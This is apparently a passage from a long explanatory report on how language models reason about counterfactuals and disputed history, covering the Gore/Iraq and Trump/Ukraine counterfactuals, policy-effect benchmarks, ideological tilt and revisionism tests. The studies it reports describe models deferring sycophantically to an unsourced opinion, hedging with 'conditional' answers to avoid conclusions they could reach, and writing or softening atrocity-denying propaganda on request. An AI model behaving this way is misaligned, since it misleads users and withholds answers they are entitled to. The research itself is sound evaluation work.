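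Both sides have problems with cotenability. Supporters cannot assume there would have been no withdrawal from Afghanistan, because Trump's administration had agreed in 2020 to leave by May 2021. They have to argue that Trump would have broken the agreement or handled the exit better. The timing also weakens this part of their case, because Russia first massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, months before Kabul fell. Opponents cannot assume that the West would have responded as it did under Biden. *What if?*, a peer-reviewed study of the two presidents' personalities, concludes that Trump would have been very unlikely to share US intelligence or rally NATO behind Ukraine.

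That study takes the invasion as given, so it does not test Trump's claim. Its conclusion could also support either side. If Putin had expected a divided NATO, he might have found invading more attractive, or he might have thought he could get what he wanted without fighting.

Events after Trump returned to office provide some further evidence. The Bulwark's *The Myth of Trumpian Deterrence* notes that Russia kept attacking, and that when Trump proposed a 30-day ceasefire in March 2025, Ukraine accepted and Russia did not. This makes it harder to believe that Putin would have done as Trump asked. But stopping a war is different from preventing one, because by then Russia had lost a great many soldiers and held about a fifth of Ukraine, so Putin had much more to lose by stopping than he would have had by not invading.

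Deterrence theory cannot settle the matter either, since both sides can use it. They disagree about how much Putin wanted Ukraine and what he expected Washington to do, and historians have no access to the Russian records that might show this. A model can offer only a rough judgement, such as a chance of about one in three that Russia would not have launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, whether because of deterrence or concessions.

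The claim about Gore gets 70% and the claim about Trump only a third, mainly because an American president decides whether the United States invades Iraq but can only influence whether Russia invades Ukraine. The same reasoning applies to a Democrat's claim that Iran would have kept to the 2015 nuclear deal under Hillary Clinton. Clinton could have kept the United States in the deal, but Iran would still have decided for itself whether to comply.

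### Are these just parlour games?

Some eminent historians have thought nobody should answer such questions. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Michael Oakeshott called them "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, complained in 2013 that counterfactual history is full of wishful thinking. He also thought conservatives wrote most of it, because it gives so much importance to the choices of a few powerful people.

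Their opponents reply that historians who explain events cannot avoid counterfactuals, and that these critics used them too. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr described Stalin as having hijacked the Russian Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Ferguson quotes Evans writing, in his own history of the Nazis' rise, that things might have gone differently at almost every turn. Evans's argument against counterfactuals also contains one, because he says that historians prefer to find so many causes for an event that it would still have happened without one of them.

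The charge that these exercises are arbitrary and self-serving is harder to answer. Levy concedes that scholars who stress chance and scholars who stress deep social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. The method itself may also be biased. Elman and colleagues report the historian Francis Gavin's worry that it draws attention to individuals and accidents because those are the easiest things to imagine away. A President Gore is much easier to picture than a United States without overwhelming military power in 2003, but that doesn't make the choice of president more important. The criteria can't remove such biases, but people who apply them have to show which assumptions they are relying on.

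### What experts' politics and hindsight do to their judgement

Tetlock found that experts' beliefs strongly affect which counterfactuals they accept. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists on the Soviet Union to judge several turning points. Those on the left were more willing to believe that Soviet communism would have become gentler much sooner if the party had removed Stalin. Conservatives tended to think the system would have stayed brutal without him. These answers fit the experts' politics, since the conservative answer blames communism itself and the left-wing answer puts more of the blame on Stalin.

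In a 1998 paper, Tetlock showed that experts also use near misses selectively. They tended to reject the idea that history had almost gone another way when that idea threatened a theory they favoured. When their own forecasts failed, they readily said that the predicted event had nearly happened. Both habits were stronger in experts who liked simple, definite explanations. The experts may still have been right in particular cases, and a person's theory of communism should affect what they think about Stalin. The problem is that they held the near misses they disliked to a higher standard.

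The wording of a question can also change the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful outcome to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and also when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically these are the same moment, but the experts saw more room for a different ending when asked about the violent outcomes. A language model can test its own answer in a similar way by separately estimating the chance that Gore would have invaded and the chance that he would not. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one estimate is wrong.

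A related error is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once it is known. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had actually given to events they believed had happened. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Language models may well pick up the same bias, because they learn largely from accounts written after the event, and those accounts tend to explain the outcome that occurred, as many did with the Iraq War after 2003.

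Levy reports that thinking through alternative outcomes can partly correct hindsight bias. But Tetlock and Lebow later found, in work on the missile crisis, that experts who imagined many alternatives in detail gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. For Ukraine, a model should therefore divide 100% among an invasion, successful deterrence and a deal that made invading unnecessary, instead of judging each outcome separately.

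### What a model can responsibly say

An answer to claims like these should include a rough probability, the least certain step in the reasoning, and the evidence that would change the estimate. The probability should be a round number, since nobody can tell a 68% chance of peace under Gore from a 72% chance. Naming the least certain step gives the user something specific to disagree with. It also keeps a long list of well-known facts from obscuring a guess about one person's decision.

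Asked whether Gore would have invaded Iraq, a model might reply, "He probably wouldn't have, though I'm only about 70% confident. He would quite likely have threatened force to get inspectors back into Iraq. I'm least sure whether he would have invaded when the inspectors didn't get full cooperation. I'd think a war under Gore more likely if new records showed that Bush was still undecided in early 2003, because that would mean diplomacy could lead to war even under a president who hadn't already chosen it."

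On Ukraine, it might reply, "It's possible that Russia wouldn't have invaded in 2022 if Trump had been president, but I'd put the chance at around one in three. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that Putin's decision depended mainly on who was president. Russian records showing that he held back in Trump's first term because he feared Trump's response would raise my estimate a lot, and records showing that he had settled on an invasion before Biden took office would lower it."

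## How accurately models judge policy effects

Although nobody can check a language model's answer about a Gore presidency, economists have estimated the effects of many real policies. Researchers can ask a model which way an outcome would have moved without one of these policies and compare its answer with the published result. In two such tests from 2026, most models got most answers right. Their accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question and, for most models in the larger test, on which political side the evidence favoured.

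### Forty policies and five prompts

For *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He chose 40 policies from 11 countries, each covered by at least one peer-reviewed study. They include smaller classes in Tennessee, Australia's gun buyback and Britain's minimum wage. Four models answered a question about each policy ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers in total. The models were right 79.6% of the time. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63% and 65% on the same cases.

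That average combines two kinds of question. For 14 policies, the question was yes-or-no, such as whether a minimum wage rise had reduced employment. Models got 98.7% of these right, but the correct answer was always "no", so answering "no" every time would have scored 100%. For the other 26, the model had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". Accuracy on these was 69.3%, compared with 33% for guessing, and it varied widely with the prompt.

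| Prompt | Correct on directional questions |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% |
| Model told that it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| Model told to think step by step | 93.1% |
| Model told to list mechanisms and confounders, then predict | 94.0% |
| Model told that some analysts see no effect | 34.2% |

The study describes the last prompt as an invented consensus of analysts, but in the actual wording only "some analysts argue" that the policy had no meaningful effect, and the model is asked whether it agrees. "No significant change" was never the right answer to a directional question, so a model that accepted the suggestion always got it wrong. The prompt is also somewhat confusing, because it contains two yes-or-no questions but requires one of the three directional answers. Even so, accuracy fell by more than half in response to a claim with no source or evidence. This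 resembles sycophancy, though the user is only passing on somebody else's opinion.

Telling the model that it was an expert also made it less accurate. In about 65% of its errors under that prompt, the model answered "no significant change", which Yanjie He attributes to excessive caution.

Accuracy also varied widely by model. Averaged over all five prompts, GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of the directional questions right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.7% and GPT-4.1 got 51.7%. Using each model's most common answer from ten attempts raised overall accuracy only to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. A user who gets the same answer three times has therefore learned little about whether it is correct.

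### Does reasoning help less when the truth is surprising?

The study's main claim is about chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Yanjie He sorted the policies into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive cases. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price.

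Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious directional questions but only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. In the study's statistical model, which also includes the yes-or-no questions, reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious cases. On counter-intuitive cases the multiplier was much smaller:

17.3 × 0.278 ≈ 4.8

If a model would otherwise get a question right half the time, the first multiplier raises its chance of a correct answer to about 95%, and the second raises it to about 83%. Yanjie He calls this the "chain-of-thought paradox" and argues that the reasoning starts from the same intuition that causes the error, then only partly corrects for that intuition.

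Reasoning helped with both obvious and counter-intuitive cases, so "paradox" is a strong word for the result. There are also reasons to doubt that intuition misled the models. If it had, they should have done worse on counter-intuitive cases, but across all prompts they answered 69.0% of those directional questions correctly and 68.2% of the obvious ones. With the plain question, they got 70% of the counter-intuitive ones right, and the published averages imply between 69% and 73% for the obvious ones. They did worse on counter-intuitive cases only when they reasoned step by step, getting 83.8% right, compared with at least 96% of obvious cases.

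The mix of questions also makes the odds hard to interpret. Of the 21 counter-intuitive cases, 13 were yes-or-no questions with the answer "no", which the models already got right close to 100% of the time, so reasoning could hardly improve their accuracy. None of the obvious cases were like this. The comparison of 26.7 and 13.8 points avoids this problem, but it is based on only eight counter-intuitive policies.

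It is also unclear which results count as surprising. Yanjie He sorted the cases and then checked the labels against the predictions of three human raters. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In politics, people's expectations also depend on which side they are on. The study lists the finding that right-to-carry gun laws increase violent crime as counter-intuitive, but many supporters of gun control would find it obvious.

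Some of the errors may come from failing to reverse the sign of the effect. The directional questions are about what would have happened without the policy, so if smaller classes raised test scores, the correct answer is "decrease", because scores would have been lower without them. A model can have the research right and still miss this step. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of wrong answers were "decrease", which fits this mistake, though the published results don't show how many errors it explains. Writing out the reasoning would help catch the mistake, even in obvious cases, and a model can avoid it by answering in a full sentence, such as "unemployment would have been higher without the law".

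### When the two sides expect different effects

The 40 policies are a poor test of political tilt because the study did not sort them by which side each result supports. Donggyu Lee and colleagues sorted a much larger set of findings this way in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They began with *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. The model reads a short description of the setting, the policy or other cause, and the outcome, then predicts whether the published effect was positive, negative, not significant or mixed.

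To find the contested cases, Lee and colleagues asked four language models what effect supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect, without showing the models the published result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about 10% of the total. For example, free-market supporters would usually expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while supporters of intervention would not. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications. One accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

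Lee and colleagues then tested 20 models. Thirteen were closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, and seven were open models, which anyone can download.

| Average accuracy | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested findings | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| All contested findings | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Contested, and the result fits the pro-government view | 72.5% | 66.1% |
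| Contested, and the result fits the pro-market view | 64.1% | 51.9% |

The last two rows cover 878 findings. The other 178 fit neither side's expectation, for instance because one side expected a rise, the other expected a fall, and the study found no significant effect. The averages imply that closed models got only about 21% of those 178 right. On the 878 findings where one side was right, closed models averaged about 69%, only five or six points below their score on uncontested findings. Much of the drop on contested subjects therefore comes from results that neither side predicted. A model deciding between a left-wing and a right-wing claim should consider whether both are wrong.

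Lee and colleagues measure political tilt in two ways:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the pro-government view is right − accuracy when the pro-market view is right

error bias = 100 × (pro-government errors − pro-market errors) / all errors

GPT-5.2 scored 74.4% on pro-government findings and 64.2% on pro-market ones, an accuracy gap of +10.2 points. The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models and averaged +8.5 points for closed models and +14.2 for open ones. A pro-government error is a wrong answer that matches what the pro-government side expected. The error bias was positive for 15 models and averaged +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones.

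The error bias understates the tilt because the benchmark has 507 pro-government findings and only 371 pro-market ones. A model cannot make a pro-government error on a finding where the pro-government view is right, so the larger group gives it more chances to make pro-market errors. GPT-5.2 missed about 130 of the 507 pro-government findings (about 26%) and about 133 of the 371 pro-market ones (about 36%), but its error bias was only +0.8.

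Three models had a small gap in the other direction: Claude Opus 4.6 (−3.3 points), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.9) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.4). Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate model on both contested and uncontested findings. The gap has tended to shrink in newer models, though GPT-5.2 is an exception. It also varied by subject, from 20.2 points in health care to 1.0 in trade, so a user can't assume that every model leans towards government on every economic question.

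Most of the gap remained after Lee and colleagues accounted for the possibility that pro-market findings are harder to predict. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings on each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points and stayed positive for the same 17 models, while the number of models with a positive error bias rose from 15 to 18. GPT-5-mini's ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, but difficulty could explain most of the gap only through some aspect the ratings don't capture.

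Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the tilt by putting a related finding in the prompt as an example. Models shown a pro-market example became 4.6 points less likely to give the pro-market answer when it was right. A pro-government example made them 2.8 points less likely to give a correct pro-government answer. The effect varied widely between models, and each comparison used fewer than 160 findings, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But adding one example is clearly not a dependable fix, and rewording the instructions did not remove the gap either.

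### Is the published result a fair answer key?

Both tests count an answer as wrong if it disagrees with a published study. A single study can be mistaken, as the 73 teams showed when they analysed the same immigration data, so the tests could mark a correct answer wrong. "Not significant" can also mean that a study was too small to detect an effect.

Selection is a more serious worry for the political comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published record depends on which questions economists study and which results journals accept. In their benchmark, 57.7% of the 878 findings fit the pro-government view. If journals publish pro-government findings more readily than equally good pro-market ones, a model with a pro-government tilt will look more accurate than it is.

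The imbalance could also produce an accuracy gap in a model with no political preference. If a model knew only that most findings of this kind fit the pro-government view, its best guess would be the pro-government answer every time. It would then score 100% on findings that fit that view and 0% on findings that fit the opposing one. Among predictions that matched one side's expectation, the models tested chose the pro-government answer 59.5% of the time, very close to its actual share. Lee and colleagues tested a related possibility by adjusting for whether each published effect was positive or negative. This reduced their estimate of the pro-government advantage by about a tenth, but a model with no other information would still do best by guessing the more common answer.

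Whatever the cause, a user with a correct pro-market claim is more likely to get a wrong answer from most of these models. Answering according to what similar policies usually do is a reasonable strategy for a test, but it works poorly for a particular claim because the user wants to know about one policy. A model should look for studies of that policy before relying on its general impression of such policies.

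A result that is correct in one setting may not apply in another. *EconCausal* reports that models did well when the setting was explicit but often kept predicting the familiar direction of the effect when the setting changed. Applying estimates from normal times to the 2009 stimulus would be a similar mistake.

### Right-to-carry laws as a test of the answer key

The hardest question in Yanjie He's test was about right-to-carry laws, which either guarantee a concealed-carry permit to anyone who qualifies ("shall-issue" laws) or require no permit at all. According to the answer key, violent crime would have been lower without these laws. Models gave that answer only 38% of the time.

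The key relies on *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017), which used synthetic controls to estimate that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after a state adopted a right-to-carry law than it would have been without the law. The paper's preferred estimate from a more conventional comparison of states over time was a 9% increase.

Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell replied in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?* (2019) that these results were fragile and "most likely incorrect". They criticised the synthetic controls and the decision to weight states by population, which gives large states more influence. Donohue and colleagues answered in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime* that coding errors had spoiled all of Moody and Marvell's estimates, and that the pair's own synthetic controls, once combined, implied a 16% increase.

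Other research has mostly supported Donohue. RAND's 2026 review finds "supportive" evidence that shall-issue laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty. "Supportive" is RAND's highest rating. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told the magazine Governing that the rating requires a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings.

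Most of this research treats shall-issue and permitless carry as one policy, although many states have since dropped the permit. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* describes a July 2026 study of 11 states that made this change between 2015 and 2019. In the following year, the change raised violent crime by about 7% and firearm assaults by about 12%. The study does not show whether the effect lasts beyond that year.

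The answer key is therefore defensible, though Yanjie He acknowledges that researchers still debate this finding. A good reply would be that violent crime would probably have been lower without the laws, and that most recent research supports this but some researchers dispute it. The test cannot give credit for that summary of the research. A score of 38% also doesn't mean that the models' answers were based on the view that guns deter crime. A model that could correctly report Donohue's result would also have been marked wrong if it answered "increase" because the laws increased crime.

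### Tests that supply the causal rules

Formal tests of causal reasoning avoid arguments about evidence by stating the causes in the question. CLadder, released in 2023, uses a computer program to write yes-or-no questions that describe how several things affect each other and usually give some probabilities. Early models scored only slightly better than chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 95% when it reasoned before answering.

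Clarke and colleagues doubt that this shows much causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as the length of the question and which of its first two probabilities was larger, and it scored 87%. When they deleted the description of what causes what, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. When they deleted all the probabilities, which made the questions impossible to work out, the models still did clearly better than chance. They think the models most likely learned patterns in the program's questions from copies in their training data.

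In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues replaced real subjects with made-up words so that general knowledge would not help. A typical question describes a chain of nonsense events, each causing the next, and asks whether the last would occur without the first. GPT-4o got 53% of the 1,200 questions right, when guessing would give 50%. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, did no better, scoring 52% according to Clarke and colleagues.

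That score may understate the model's ability. Chen and colleagues got a much older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to about 90% by making it list the rules, apply the change, trace the consequences and check the result. GPT-5.6 Sol can surely follow a chain of nine events. It may have read the questions differently, because "A causes B" does not rule out other causes of B, so B might still happen without A.

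Whichever explanation is right, these tests measure deduction from rules that the question supplies. Given that the stimulus raised spending and that spending raises employment, a model can easily deduce that employment would have been lower without the stimulus. It is harder to estimate how much employment an extra dollar of spending created in 2009, and skill at reasoning with nonsense words doesn't provide that estimate.

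*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, which is attractive for political counterfactuals because it needs no answer key. The model answers a question, answers it again after an imagined change, and answers a third time after undoing the change. The first and third answers should match. For the stimulus, a model could state the unemployment rate in early 2010, estimate it without the law, and then estimate it again with the law restored. If the estimate doesn't return to about 9.8%, the model's reasoning contains an error.

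The check can detect incoherence but not a wrong estimate. A model that estimates the law cut unemployment by five points would pass as easily as one that estimates it had no effect. A model can also pass by copying its first answer, so Lin and colleagues suggest running the steps separately where this is a risk. They tested the method on mathematics and programming, using fairly small open models, and it didn't improve accuracy for every model.

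### Newer models and open-ended answers

GPT-5.2 answered 94% of the directional policy questions correctly, and companies have released stronger models since. Open-ended questions may now be the harder problem. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the long-run consequences of an imagined change. Those two came first and second, but all six fell well short of full marks. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences usually follow more stable rules.

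Models may also avoid a conclusion they could have reached. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) asked models to label 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the answer depends on something unstated. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It labeled only 20% of the invalid claims correctly, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

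Yet GPT-5.2 easily came first in Yanjie He's test, which did not allow "it depends" as an answer. The two tests used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a model may well be able to identify the direction of a policy's effect and still leave it out of its answer. If a user asks whether the stimulus reduced unemployment in 2010, "it depends on your assumptions" is a worse answer than "yes, probably, though economists disagree about how much".

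## How models answer questions about disputed history

Most tests of language models on disputed history cover what happened rather than what a different policy would have done. In 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The fallout contaminated villages in the Urals, and the government hid the disaster for decades. Calling it a minor industrial accident is wrong about what happened, whereas saying that fewer villagers would have been exposed if officials had evacuated them at once is a counterfactual claim.

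### Five hundred events, each with two accounts

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset for testing how models handle such disputes. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, including Kyshtym. For each event, the researchers wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or political movement has promoted. No professional historians helped build the dataset, and seven countries supply 84% of the events.

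Gemma 3, a Google model, turned each event into 11 requests, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a fact check and a social media post. Five small or medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. The researchers repeated the test with requests that pushed for the revisionist account, such as one for a post defending a country against "false accusations".

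| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers to revisionist requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

After neutral requests, the models presented the revisionist account as true in only 0.8% to 4.2% of their non-factual answers. The main failure was softening or leaving out the central facts, which accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Readers who don't know about the event are unlikely to notice what is missing. Grok-3-mini was more prone to false balance, treating the two accounts as equally valid in 44.7% of its non-factual answers.

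Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook chapters produced some of the fewest. A museum label has only about 80 words, so length may explain some omissions. Other errors seem to come from missing knowledge. For example, when a request for a label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 didn't name Kyshtym, the model invented a burst dam. The models also did much worse on Guinea (38% non-factual) than on Germany (11%), perhaps because less has been written in English about Guinea's history.

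### What the revisionism rates measure

The rates of 80.7% to 96.9% mostly show that models will write propaganda on request. This is a problem because a misleading speech can fool its audience. But the same models usually answered neutral requests correctly, so they had not simply accepted the revisionist account. Similarly, asking a model to write an article arguing that the stimulus failed is different from asking whether it did.

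The neutral rates depend on a lopsided grading rule. The judges had instructions to fail answers that played down an atrocity, but not to fail an answer for giving a higher death toll than the factual account, so a model could exaggerate and still pass. Some answers that failed had admitted the core facts but hedged a little or made small errors. The judges put about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's non-factual answers in this group.

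The benchmark measures agreement with a reference account, so it can't show whether a model's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. Historians may be certain that a famine happened but much less certain how many people it killed. A model that states one death toll as fact can pass as easily as one that gives a range and explains why estimates differ.

The check on the judges was also small. Five graduate students in language technology rated 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched the students' majority about 86% of the time. The students agreed with one another only moderately.

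### Romanian history in four languages

A model can also give different answers to the same question. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. The models included versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Kimi. One statement was that Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Another was that Romania planned and carried out an attack on the area around Budapest after the First World War.

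Each model had to answer "yes" or "no", rate its agreement from 1 to 10, and then write an essay whose stance another model scored. Each model went through the whole test four times with identical settings.

| Language | Same yes-or-no answer in all four runs | Average standard deviation of the 1–10 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 0.59 |
| Hungarian | 75% | 0.87 |
| Romanian | 78% | 0.74 |
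| Russian | 81% | 0.70 |

In English, models changed their answer at least once in a quarter of cases. A fairly consistent model can still do this, because one that says "yes" 93% of the time has only about a 75% chance of saying it four times in a row. Cocu and colleagues also report that models often gave a rating that contradicted their "yes" or "no". Gemma and Kimi were among the steadiest models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model and a small Mistral model changed their answers a lot. The steadiest models were not always the most accurate or neutral.

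The language made little difference when the record was clear. Models largely agreed in all four languages that the Antonescu regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. They disagreed much more about the statement that the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the overall consensus, the Russian answers scored only 0.15. The Hungarian answers about Transylvania's population in 1918 scored 0.38.

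Cocu and colleagues blame the different national histories in each language's training data. This is plausible, since *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which compares accounts of three disputed events in Romanian history, explains that each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, who often rely on their own country's historians. Translation could also play a part if a word like "irrefutable" is stronger in one language than in another.

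Some of the instability comes from the test's instruction not to answer "it depends", because several statements don't have a factual yes-or-no answer. Whether the 1920 Treaty of Trianon was an injustice to Hungarians is partly a question of values. The statement that Romanian resistance to the Ottomans defended Western Europe implies a counterfactual, that the Ottomans would otherwise have been a greater threat further west. A model that assigned this a 60% probability could reasonably answer "yes" in one run and "no" in the next.

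Answers that change with the language of the question are harder to justify. The evidence about who lived in Transylvania in 1918 is the same whether someone asks in Hungarian or Romanian, so a model should reach the same conclusion in both languages.

### Choosing between national viewpoints

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested whether models favour particular countries. They collected 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, and wrote a neutral description and two national viewpoints for each. Models could choose either viewpoint, call both equally correct or reject both.

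On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose it 71% of the time, so models don't simply favour the country that made them. Asking for an unbiased answer made little difference. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models tested chose the Chinese viewpoint at least 92% of the time.

The study doesn't establish which accounts are correct, so a preference for American accounts could be bias or could partly reflect better evidence for them. When Salnikov and colleagues labelled each viewpoint with the wrong country, GPT-4o-mini rejected both viewpoints 43% of the time, compared with 7% when the labels were right. The researchers suggest that the models may have been confused, but it is also reasonable to reject a viewpoint attributed to the wrong country.

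### Tests based on historians' work

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models using Seshat, a scholarly database with 36,000 data points on about 600 past societies. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, when guessing would give 25%. It had scored about 96% on a test of high-school world history. Newer models may do much better, but the gap shows that an easy history test reveals little about specialist knowledge.

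Hauser and colleagues asked models whether something, such as a type of weapon or institution, was present, absent, inferred to be present or inferred to be absent. Historians use the "inferred" options when direct evidence is thin, so the test covered the strength of the evidence as well as what it suggested. This makes the test particularly relevant to disputed claims, although it distinguished only two levels of strength and did not ask for a probability.

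In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. On the questions other than exam-style essays, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100. There were about 27 criteria per question, so a correct but brief answer could lose many marks. The models were especially weak at combining conflicting viewpoints. Most met 2% to 12% of the criteria for this, and the best met 23%.

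Gao and colleagues' test left out the hardest disputes, because they discarded questions so contested that historians couldn't agree on stable marking criteria. They also found that asking models to act as historians worked better than asking them to reason step by step. In Yanjie He's test of policy effects, step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, while giving models an expert role made their answers worse. Neither instruction, then, reliably improves answers about the past.

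### Open "what if" questions

*The Illusion of What If* comes closer to testing counterfactual history. Its 220 questions include 79 on the humanities and social sciences, and its sources include Quora and an alternate-history forum. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100.

The most common problem in weak answers was a missing or unsupported link between a cause and its supposed consequence. This occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 60% to 70% of the other models'. Many answers also did not stick to the imagined change, such as by describing a world without smartphones and then assuming that everybody has mobile internet. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the others'.

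The grader was GPT-5.4, and its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans). But the scores measure whether an explanation is complete and coherent, not whether the imagined outcome was likely. A detailed, coherent story in which Gore invades Iraq could score highly even if it was improbable. The criteria penalise overconfident speculation, but there is no record of a Gore presidency against which to check the model's confidence.

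### Models that have never read about the outcome

Hindsight bias would be less of a problem if a model's training data didn't include how history turned out, but instructing the model to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write convincingly in the style of the period. After further training on old texts, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell it from real period prose.

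Some researchers train models from scratch on old text. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes work in Zurich and Mannheim that aims to reconstruct past beliefs and forecast elections without knowledge of later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931. The model assigns a lower probability to the wording of descriptions of later events, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s.

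Models meant to stop at a certain date can still learn about later events. Levine and colleagues found that their model had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced a similar leak to library records that dated a journal by its first issue. The training data therefore included volumes published decades later, and a model meant to stop at 1913 could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

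In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a classical Chinese model on books thought to have been written before 1840. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising to it as events up to 1820. But a separate audit of the books found later material that none of Liu's tests on the model had detected. Greater surprise at later events therefore doesn't show that a model's training data contains nothing about them.

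These models also contain little knowledge of events before their cutoffs. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the best version of their 1913 model gave the right year and some correct detail for only 6.2% of such events, and the talkie model did so for 34.5%. Luo and colleagues list forecasts of past events only as future work.

More recent cutoffs would be more useful for most political arguments. Luo and colleagues mention models built for finance with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could ask the one with a 2008 cutoff to forecast unemployment with and without a stimulus. But it might underestimate the recession, as Romer and Bernstein did. Later data can bias a judgement about what would have happened, but they can also improve it.

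### Why accuracy about the past is not enough

A model can describe the Kyshtym disaster accurately by repeating what historians have established. But no document records how much radiation the villagers would have received if officials had evacuated them immediately, so a model has to estimate it by considering how quickly people could have left and how much of their exposure came in the first few hours. A model that understates the disaster will probably get this estimate wrong too, because the estimate depends on the facts.

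A model should also answer the two disputes differently. It should not treat the Soviet denials as one of two reasonable views about whether the disaster happened. But informed people could reasonably disagree about how much harm a faster evacuation would have prevented, so a model that dismissed one side as revisionist would be overconfident. If a user says that Soviet secrecy made the disaster far worse, the model should state plainly that officials hid it, then give a separate, less certain estimate of the harm that openness would have prevented.

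## Measuring calibration when the true answer is never seen

If a model puts the chance of peace under a Gore presidency at 70%, nobody can check whether that was a good estimate. Researchers can check the probabilities in ordinary forecasts, but the formulas they use require the actual outcome, which is never observed for a counterfactual.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

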